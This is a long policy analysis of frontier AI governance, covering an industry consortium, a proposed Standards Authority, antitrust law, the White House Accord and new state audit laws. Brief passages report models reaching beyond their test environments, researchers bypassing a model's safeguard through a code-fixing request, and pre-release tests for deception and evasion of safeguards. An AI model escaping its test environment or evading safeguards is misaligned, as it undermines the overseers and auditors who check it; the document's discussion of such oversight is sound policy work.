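Access to the model did not give maintainers enough time to deal with the flaws it found. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75, partly because many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic later offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help to secure open-source software, but maintainers could still only ask it to change the pace of reporting, which they could have helped to set if they had sat on a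 joint board.

Fathom's *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution* raises the most serious objection. Fathom, a non-profit that takes no money from AI developers, praises Anthropic's response but points out that nothing required it or obliges the next developer to do the same. A careful developer gives defenders a few extra months, but that advantage ends if a less careful one releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

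### Building the consortium in the right order

Hall argues that joining would feel less like submitting to a competitor if the group had its own board, funding and way of making decisions. Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing despite competing with Anthropic, but they received a useful tool and didn't have to submit anything for review. A consortium that examined their unreleased models would ask much more of them.

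Hall does not say in what order Anthropic should give up control. The order matters because a founder that writes all the rules before stepping back can keep control through them.

Glasswing is a programme inside Anthropic, which is why the company could fold it into another programme in October. A consortium needs to be a separate legal entity so that Anthropic cannot close or absorb it. Its charter also has to specify from the start whether it will evaluate models. Companies that join to repair software have not agreed to have their next release examined, and they would reasonably object if the consortium claimed that power later.

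**Members should pool their funding and commit it in advance.** Anthropic's $100 million in credits would be a poor way to fund the consortium, because credits buy only Anthropic's product and cannot pay an assessor's salary. The consortium needs cash, and it must be able to survive the loss of any one contributor. Suppose it costs $20 million a year and has five members. If Anthropic pays $12 million and the others pay $2 million each, Anthropic can take away 60 percent of the budget by leaving after an unwelcome finding. If each member pays $4 million and must give two years' notice, the others have two years to find an extra $1 million a year each. Equal fees would be hard on a small developer, so a formula based on revenue, with a cap on any one company's share, would probably be better.

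**The founder should not control the board.** The Global Network Initiative brings together companies, campaign groups, investors and academics to protect free expression and privacy online. Its *Governance Charter* allows no company more than one representative on the board at a time. This stops a founder from filling the board with its own staff, but an AI consortium would need to go further. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms, so these three companies could each hold one seat and all profit from the same Claude release.

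A safer rule would count companies with such ties together, keep developers and their commercial partners in the minority, and bar anyone from voting on a model they profit from. The founder should also have no say in choosing the outside members, whereas Meta took part in choosing the members of its Oversight Board. A panel of universities and public agencies could make the first appointments, and the board could then fill its own vacancies.

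The new board should write and publish the entry criteria, since a founder could design them to exclude a rival. A developer could qualify if it has trained a model above a stated level of ability and accepts the same tests, fees and duties as everyone else. The body should answer applications by a deadline, give reasons for refusing and allow an appeal.

Anthropic's verification programme already has some of this. Anthropic publishes the factors it considers, such as what an organisation does and whom it serves, but weighs them itself. An open consortium also needs a way to remove members that stop meeting the criteria. Otherwise, as Responsible Care shows, companies can benefit from the group's reputation while falling short of its standards.

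**Equal protection of members' secrets.** OpenAI would be foolish to show a group run by Anthropic's employees how to break the safeguards on OpenAI's next model. It needs to know that the assessors work for the consortium, that they cannot pass its information to another member, and that Anthropic has to disclose as much as OpenAI does. If the consortium protects Anthropic's secrets better than other members' secrets, rivals will share only what they would be willing to publish.

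The consortium could borrow methods from the security industry, such as the Traffic Light Protocol, which Akrites uses to label how far recipients may share a piece of information. Labels would not be enough by themselves, because assessors would still remember a competitor's methods. The consortium could also bar its staff from joining a member company for a year after they leave, though that would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

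Nearly everything the public knows about Glasswing's results comes from Anthropic. That was acceptable when the results concerned flaws in other people's software, but a consortium that judged Anthropic's own models would need the power to publish its findings without the company's permission. Otherwise, Anthropic could suppress an unfavourable report and release a favourable one.

Developers reasonably worry that a report could teach attackers how to defeat a model's safeguards. Security researchers face a similar risk, and by convention they disclose a software flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. A consortium could adapt this convention by publishing its overall verdict immediately and withholding the dangerous details until the developer fixes the problem or a deadline passes. Ninety days would be too long to withhold the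 verdict, because by then the developer might have replaced the model.

The consortium's rules on exit and amendment need to be in force before it issues its first finding. Otherwise, a company that expects a bad result can resign the day before publication or persuade its allies to weaken the standard. Amendments could require a large majority that includes most of the outside members. A departing company should have to give notice, pay its share in the meantime and accept the results for any model already under review. At the pace Amar Ujala counted in 2026, a year's notice would cover about a dozen more releases by an average large American developer.

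Even after all seven steps, the consortium could not block a release. Members could add that power by contract, for instance by agreeing to a short hold after a failed test, though most would probably resist it at first. Publishing the findings can still have consequences if others will act on them. For example, a regulator could compare them with the company's public promises, or a cloud platform could make participation a condition of access.

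Anthropic has its own reason to accept these limits. Its main worry about pausing alone is that less careful competitors would carry on, and a consortium that could inspect every leading developer would tell it whether they were doing so. Anthropic cannot learn that from a group that it leads and OpenAI avoids.

### The Model Context Protocol as a test

Anthropic has already transferred the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which it created, to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. MCP, which Anthropic's rivals also use, is a standard way for AI models to connect to outside tools and data, such as a company's database or an employee's calendar. By April 2026, Zemlin was listing MCP among the Linux Foundation's most important technologies, alongside Linux and PyTorch.

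The transfer shows that Anthropic can complete the first step, because a neutral organisation is now in charge of the protocol. It is much weaker evidence about the other steps, since most of them are easier or unnecessary for a protocol.

| Step | A shared protocol | Judgment of members' models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity and charter | Looks after a specification | Also needs contracts that bind each developer |
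| Pooled funding | Companies can lend their own engineers | Needs its own assessors and computing power |
| Board | Users can share control | Companies under review must be in the minority |
| Entry criteria | Anyone can use the protocol without joining | A developer must join before anyone can review it |
| Members' secrets | The specification is public | Assessors see unreleased models and their weaknesses |
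| Published findings | No company is on trial | A bad verdict can cost a developer customers |
| Exit and amendment | A dissatisfied user can copy the protocol and change it | A dissatisfied developer escapes review |

Incentives explain most of the difference. A connection standard becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, because tools built for other companies' models can then work with Claude too. Rivals are more likely to adopt a standard that a competitor does not own, so Anthropic could benefit from giving up control. It has no such commercial reason to let outsiders decide that its new model is unsafe, because the benefits of that decision go mostly to the public while Anthropic bears the losses from any delay.

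Copying the usual structure of an open-source foundation would not solve this problem. The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, another Linux Foundation project, develops encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. Under its *TAC Charter*, each Premier Member appoints a voting representative to the technical committee, up to a total of seven. Other committee members represent researchers and individual projects. This makes sense when the members all want working encryption, but in an AI consortium it could give the companies under review enough votes to choose their own tests.

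A consortium could start by deciding which defenders may use the most capable cyber models. Companies would find this decision harder to hand over than a protocol, but easier than judgment of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI now run separate admission schemes, so a security firm that wants both companies' models has to satisfy both. A joint body could check each applicant once against published criteria and hear appeals from those it refused. The developers would still control their releases, and they might insist on a right to cut off a customer in an emergency. But they would have given an outside body a decision with commercial consequences, and they could see how well it kept their secrets before trusting it with an unreleased model.

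## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI stayed out of Project Glasswing, but by September 2026 it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that would set safety standards for the most capable models. The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from a proposal that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July. Unlike his proposal, the version the companies were designing in September had no government backing.

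### Hassabis's plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks the United States to set up a standards body modeled on FINRA. The industry would provide most of its funding, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with developers for staff. The federal government would oversee it, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help it test for risks to national security.

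The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold. Any organisation with a model above the threshold would count as a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether its model was open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would give the body up to 30 days to test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards.

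Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis writes only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with him, reports a stronger promise that the board would have an independent majority. If the experts were a minority, industry members could outvote them on questions such as the pass mark. He also told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end".

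The workload looks manageable. Amar Ujala counted roughly one release a week across four large American developers. At that rate, the body would have about four models under review at any time, even if each needed the full 30 days. Some would presumably fall below the threshold.

Writing the tests would be harder. The body would at first consult the developers on them and update them perhaps every quarter. Hassabis wants it to write its own secret tests eventually, so that developers cannot train their models to pass. But the voluntary phase is supposed to show that the tests work, and the developers would know a good deal about the questions then. Hassabis also does not say who would decide when the tests were ready to become compulsory. If the decision needed the developers' agreement, they could prolong the voluntary phase for years.

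The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June suggests what the plan could achieve. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of the model's safeguards. Anthropic says they did this by asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Assessors with 30 days might well have found such a simple technique before release, and if they had missed it, an agreed repair process could have dealt with it. However, the plan would have left the government's export-control powers unchanged, so officials who disagreed with the assessors could still have forced the model offline.

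### Amodei's case for a federal agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a stricter proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. It compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three dangers. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

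The two plans overlap more than the comparisons with FINRA and the FAA suggest. Amodei would accept private evaluators if the government authorised and inspected them, so an industry-funded body could do much of the testing under either plan. The plans differ mainly on the period before testing becomes compulsory. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer could release a model that had failed the early tests, whereas Amodei would give the government power to block such a release from the start.

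According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a third model, in which an American-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would certify countries and companies. Those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. This is a much clearer penalty for staying out than any in the first phase of Hassabis's plan.

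Peach Bottom supports Amodei's view, because the regulator's order worked where INPO's advice had failed. But an agency that can block a model can also abuse that power. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under the White House's control. Amodei anticipates this objection and would limit the power to the four dangers and add protection against political favouritism, though he does not specify what kind.

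Amodei also acknowledges that legislation is slow and that regulators often lack the information they need. Hassabis's plan could have started sooner, but only by postponing the power that Amodei considers essential.

### How the plan lost its government layer

President Trump had already backed away from a weaker measure. In May he declined at the last minute to sign an order that would have given the federal government up to 90 days' access to powerful models before release. The draft stated that it created no licensing requirement. According to press accounts collected in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that the voluntary review could become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, but Musk and Meta denied influencing the decision. Two months later, Hassabis proposed that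 review begin as voluntary and later become mandatory, the progression that had reportedly worried Sacks.

Even so, the administration was interested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to unnamed people cited in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do. The SEC was also an awkward choice because OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held.

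Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* relied on two people who had seen a draft. Hess (2026) wrote in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall* that progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August. A week later, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about the proposed regulator.

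Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order stalled because it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of a later report by The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The two explanations are compatible, since both men had access to Trump. According to the same summary, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

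Without the order, the companies have no supervising agency and no obvious way to make their tests compulsory. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, says that international standards bodies in banking worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". Steele (2026) also argues, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

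### What the companies were designing

By late September, according to 李, a working group was discussing four main tasks for the authority:

- support for third-party testing before release
- rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- guidance on how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments
- a scheme for deciding which auditors are qualified

The authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

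A qualification scheme for auditors may be the most useful of these ideas. Developers can currently hire lenient auditors, and outsiders can't easily tell a good report from a poor one. A common qualification would make lenient auditors harder to hire. It would need to cover independence as well as technical skill, and it should require auditors to test models. Responsible Care's auditors were also qualified, but they checked only management systems.

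The group was also considering possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Some of these people had not been formally approached, and others may no longer have been under consideration.

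Barnes and Christiano would bring the technical expertise that Meta's Oversight Board lacks. But 李 describes Christiano as an adviser to CAISI and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would need to leave that board or stay out of decisions about OpenAI's models. Krishnan might help gain the White House's support, although he told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", which suggests he would not want the new body to approve releases.

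Nearly all of these details, including the authority's title, its tasks, the candidates and the plan to start without government oversight, come from The Information's unnamed sources. OpenAI has confirmed on the record only that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal. This makes the broad outline fairly reliable, but the details could easily have changed.

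By 4 December no major news organisation had reported that the authority had opened, though the companies' target window extended into early 2027. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind, and he said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National. He may have more time to promote the plan, but he still chairs a company that the authority would judge.

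Developers may also choose their auditors before the authority can say who is qualified. According to CNA, the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, worries about leaving developers to police themselves when "the time between model generations is measured in weeks" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026).

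### Who is outside, and why

Meta is the most important American absentee. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the Accord, so it does not reject every joint commitment. Zuckerberg reportedly objected to new AI regulation. Meta's position also suggests two commercial reasons to hesitate, which would apply to any company in its place. Three of its strongest competitors would write the first standards, and Meta has long published models for download, which it cannot recall if they later fail a test.

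The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in its first round of evaluations. This is odd, because Hassabis himself told Axios that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and nuclear weapons. He also expects risks from the leading companies' closed models, so starting with those would still be worthwhile. But developers can't withdraw an open model after a mistake, as they can a closed one, so testing before release is even more important for open models.

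Smaller companies object to who makes the rules. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times quotes him as saying the dispute over the rules is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

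None of the three companies appears to have answered Gomez directly. Their best reply is the exemption in Hassabis's plan, under which a small company would have no obligations to the authority until its model reached the frontier. The exemption answers the complaint about the cost of testing reasonably well, but it is less convincing on the complaint about influence, because a company that later crossed the threshold would face rules its largest competitors had written.

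The exemption could harm the companies it is meant to protect. Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to carry prestige and sees that as a reason for companies to take part. If hospitals and banks treat the label as a sign that a model is safe, a company with a smaller but safe model will lose sales because it cannot qualify. The authority could avoid this by letting any developer volunteer for the tests, with fees that rise with revenue, and by reporting a model's safety results separately from any rating of its ability.

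Chinese developers would have little reason to submit models to a body run by three American competitors. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers, and he released his company's latest model as open source. Hess reports that the White House considered banning Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and others. A rule that admitted models once they had passed testing would give Chinese developers a reason to accept it, which a complete ban would not, although people could still download untested models from abroad.

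Countries that use frontier AI without building it are also left out. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's framework gives South Africa and other African governments no say, even though the body's decisions could affect which models reach their countries.

### When competitors may write safety rules together

Gomez's accusation also raises a question under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering whether they had any benefits. With joint product standards, courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, because a common standard can make products safer and easier to compare.

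A court will look closely at how the competitors wrote the standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of the steel pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings wanted to keep plastic ones out of a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. They recruited people to join the association that published the code and vote against the plastic pipes at its annual meeting. The Supreme Court refused to protect this campaign as political lobbying. It accepted that private standards can help competition if they reflect objective expert judgment and the procedures limit the influence of members who would profit from excluding a rival.

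By that reasoning, the authority could fairly safely require a test of whether models help people make biological weapons, especially if outside scientists designed the test. A ban on all downloadable models would be much riskier. There may be honest safety arguments for one, but if it came from three companies that earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, it would look like the vote against plastic pipes.

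The legal risk grows when exclusion from a group makes a company lose customers or suppliers. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had denied its burner a seal of approval after tests that competitors had influenced, and that member gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Later decisions gave associations more freedom to exclude companies, but less when the group has market power or controls something that competitors need.

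Hall's proposal that cloud companies turn away developers outside an oversight body resembles the gas companies' refusal, and Google would be both a founder of the authority and a cloud supplier. This complicates his second condition, because making it harder for developers to stay out makes the authority more effective but also makes exclusion easier to challenge in court. The legal risk is lower if the pressure comes from customers and insurers that each decide independently to ask for a certificate, since they have made no agreement with one another or with the developers.

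### An agreed slowdown

An agreement to slow development would be harder to defend than a shared test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a group cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition is dangerous. Hassabis's reason for wanting the option of a slowdown is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. He writes that developers are in an intense commercial and geopolitical race and that progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology.

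The courts have a sensible reason for their suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. Competitors that agree to slow all research could likewise delay work that makes their products safer.

Developers still have some lawful ways to slow down. Each can pause on its own, and an independent assessor can publish a finding that a model is dangerous and leave its developer to decide what to do. A promise by every member to hold back any model that fails a specific test is legally riskier, but a court could reasonably treat it as a safety standard. A promise by every member to train nothing larger for six months would look like a limit on output, which is a typical purpose of a cartel.

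Madhavi Singh's warning that Project Glasswing could become a front for a cartel applies more strongly to the authority. Glasswing's participants had relatively little to agree on because they had no vote on Anthropic's releases. The authority's founders would discuss standards for one another's unreleased products. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Those statements do not prove an agreement, but a plaintiff would quote them if the companies then slowed down together.

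### Protection from antitrust claims

The authority could reduce much of this risk through its own rules. Its staff should not share one member's technical secrets with another, and members should not discuss prices, customers or planned release dates at its meetings. Published criteria, written reasons and appeals would help show that an exclusion was based on safety. Largely the same rules would make the authority more independent, so reducing this risk gives its founders a selfish reason to adopt them.

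The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 also offers some antitrust protection. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying standards work before ruling it illegal. A body that notifies the government can also limit its liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover. To qualify, the body must be open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. An authority controlled by three developers might not meet those requirements. Even if it qualified, the Act would not protect the companies that take part.

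The founders could also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for a letter like the one the FTC gave the advertising industry. Such a letter would not stop Cohere or a state attorney general from suing, and a later administration could take a different view.

A joint slowdown probably needs stronger antitrust protection. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. The attorney general must first find that the agreement's purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition. The defence therefore depends on an administration that wants a slowdown, and Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Congress could instead pass a narrow exemption that required an agency to approve each slowdown and set an end date.

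When the government dropped out, developers lost a possible route to the kind of antitrust immunity found in FINRA's history. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to the commission rates the exchange had fixed for its members, because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates. Trump's draft order could not have given AI developers the same immunity, because a president cannot exempt companies from an act of Congress. But a supervising agency would have been a natural starting point for a law that did.

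### The plan and the authority against Hall's conditions

| Condition | Hassabis's plan in July | The authority as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | Mostly met if independents hold a majority, though developers would help write the first tests | Undecided, since the authority might not test models and its board rules were unknown |
| Cost of staying out | Weak at first, then strong once a pass becomes compulsory | Not met, beyond a possible loss of prestige |
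| Broad membership | Met on paper, with no way to compel Chinese developers | Not met, with three founders and no settled membership rules |
| Outside authority | Met if the government agrees to supervise | Barely met, since the FTC could act only against members that break public promises |

The September design scores poorly partly because so much of it was unfinished. In July, three experts argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that such choices would determine whether a regulator on FINRA's model worked. The founders can still make some of those choices well without the government's help, for example by writing the independent majority into the charter and letting the authority publish its findings without a developer's permission.

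The founders should recruit more members before the launch, because a group of three may be too small to hold together if one sees an advantage in leaving. Microsoft and Musk would be obvious candidates to approach first, since Microsoft's chief executive praised Hassabis's plan in July and Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Recruiting Cohere or a developer of open models would be harder, but it would do more to answer the charge that the authority is a cartel.

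According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum took a more cynical view, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a danger by creating a new organisation, which may do little to solve the problem. The authority's founders already belong to one such organisation, the Forum, and could have given it most of these tasks at any time since 2023.

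## The White House Accord and the new verification laws

On 29 September 2026, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still designing their Standards Authority, they joined Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord consists of voluntary promises about how each company will check its own models. (Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Illinois and California had already passed laws that give outside assessors a more formal role.

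Some commentators call the Accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Joint Commitment" is the title of the text that Trump posted online as the Accord, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, uses this name and considers the agreement in many ways a positive step that leaves questions unanswered.

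### Four layers of control

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for them, according to CNA.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
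| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Each company hires its own auditor to assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". The company designs the controls, so in practice this means as the company intended. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar task, and their certificates made no measurable difference to emissions. The AI companies' auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards they will presumably have to apply.

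The auditor reports to the board committee. The Accord does not provide for the government or the public to see the report, so outsiders may learn only that an audit took place. The committee could still be useful, because an AI auditor should be able to reach the directors before anything goes wrong. INPO's president briefed a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board after the NRC had already shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

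A company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty under the Accord. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Semafor still described it as nonbinding after the December meeting, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The FTC could treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but a company can keep most of these promises by doing very little. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. He will know the subject well, but a case against a signatory might embarrass the administration.

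The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Trump's signature does not protect the companies from such claims.

### A safe harbour for developers that opt in

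Legislators can give private assessment more force by rewarding developers who undergo it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed protecting these developers from lawsuits.

Ball starts with tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm that someone else wrongfully caused. A person harmed by a criminal who used an AI model might sue the developer for taking too little care. Ball thinks this is a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses, because judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. He points out that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used.

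Under his plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license several private bodies with technical skill and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one, obtain its certificate and submit to annual audits. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm caused by a user's misuse of its models. This protection, known as a safe harbour, would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw it from a developer that stopped complying.

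If a criminal used a certified model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but probably not the developer. If the model escaped from the developer's own test environment and did the same thing, they could still sue the developer. Before signing the Accord, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Ball's safe harbour would not have protected them from claims over these incidents, which seems right because developers control their own tests.

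The main objection is that private bodies would compete for clients by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that paid for ratings could take their business to whichever agency offered the highest rating. Ball's answer is that the commission can revoke the licence of a body that negligently ignores a client's failures, and every developer that body has certified then loses the safe harbour. This gives developers a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

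An example with invented numbers shows how far this works. A lenient body saves each client $10 million a year compared with a strict one. Each of its clients has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that would make the body lose its licence. All its clients would then lose the safe harbour, which would cost each of them $300 million. Clients of the strict body run no such risk. A sole client of the lenient body has an expected loss of $6 million a year, so it saves money by staying. If a second developer joins, the chance of a disaster nearly doubles, and each client's expected loss rises to almost $12 million. Either would then do better to move to the strict body, but if one moves, the other's expected loss falls back to $6 million and it does better to stay.

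Ball's rule discourages developers from crowding into a lenient body, as he intended, but a body with a single large client could survive. The threat of revocation also has to be believable. If the commission revoked the licence of a body covering three of the largest developers, it would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had behaved well. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and reserves it for serious misconduct. A lenient body might reasonably bet that the commission would never use it.

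A minimum standard set by the commission would protect more reliably against leniency. Ball would deny the commission broad rule-making powers because he worries about political interference and about rules that grow more complicated and expensive. He also wants room for specialist bodies, such as one that understands models people can download. These are good reasons to license more than one body, but every body could still be held to a few basic requirements, such as testing the model directly.

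The safe harbour would also take away victims' claims against the defendant most able to pay. Ball is open to limiting it, for instance to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Such a limit would be sensible for frontier models, since the largest disasters are the main reason to have an oversight body. But weaker legal protection would also make certification less attractive to developers, and Ball accepts that some might decline to take part.

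### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois imposed mandatory duties on developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The heaviest apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) estimates that only a handful of developers meet these thresholds.

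From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it is following its published safety framework. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted summary. The law also sets standards for auditors' expertise, bars financial conflicts of interest, and lets the agency publish a list of compliant developers, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). That list could make it easier for corporate buyers to pressure a developer, because they would not have to interpret an audit themselves.

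The developer still chooses its auditor, as under the Accord, but a public official with the power to act will read the result. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These penalties are small for the companies concerned. Even for a developer that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales.

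A less prominent part of the law, which may matter sooner, prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks. It applies from January 2027, and Illinois can penalise a first violation, which the FTC generally cannot do.

WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a point of contention for parts of the industry. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected during the debate that the law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer's precautions were adequate. But the auditors will check the developer against its own framework, and the developer can reduce the uncertainty by writing specific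 commitments into it.

The greater danger is that developers will write vague frameworks, because these will make the audits easier to pass. Illinois specifies which subjects the frameworks must cover, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights and outside evaluations, but developers decide much of what to promise on each. A common minimum, set by the state or a body like the Standards Authority, would stop the least ambitious company from having the easiest audit.

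### California's approach to assessors

The Accord and audit requirements are worth little if developers can hire anyone who claims to be an expert. California's SB 813 is meant to address this problem by recognising independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that meet requirements on expertise and method. It became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. A separate measure, AB 1405, concerns the registration of AI auditors.

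The law partly shares its origins with Ball's plan. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. An early version of the bill apparently offered a bargain similar to the one in Ball's plan, since LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that certification could have helped protect developers in civil lawsuits.

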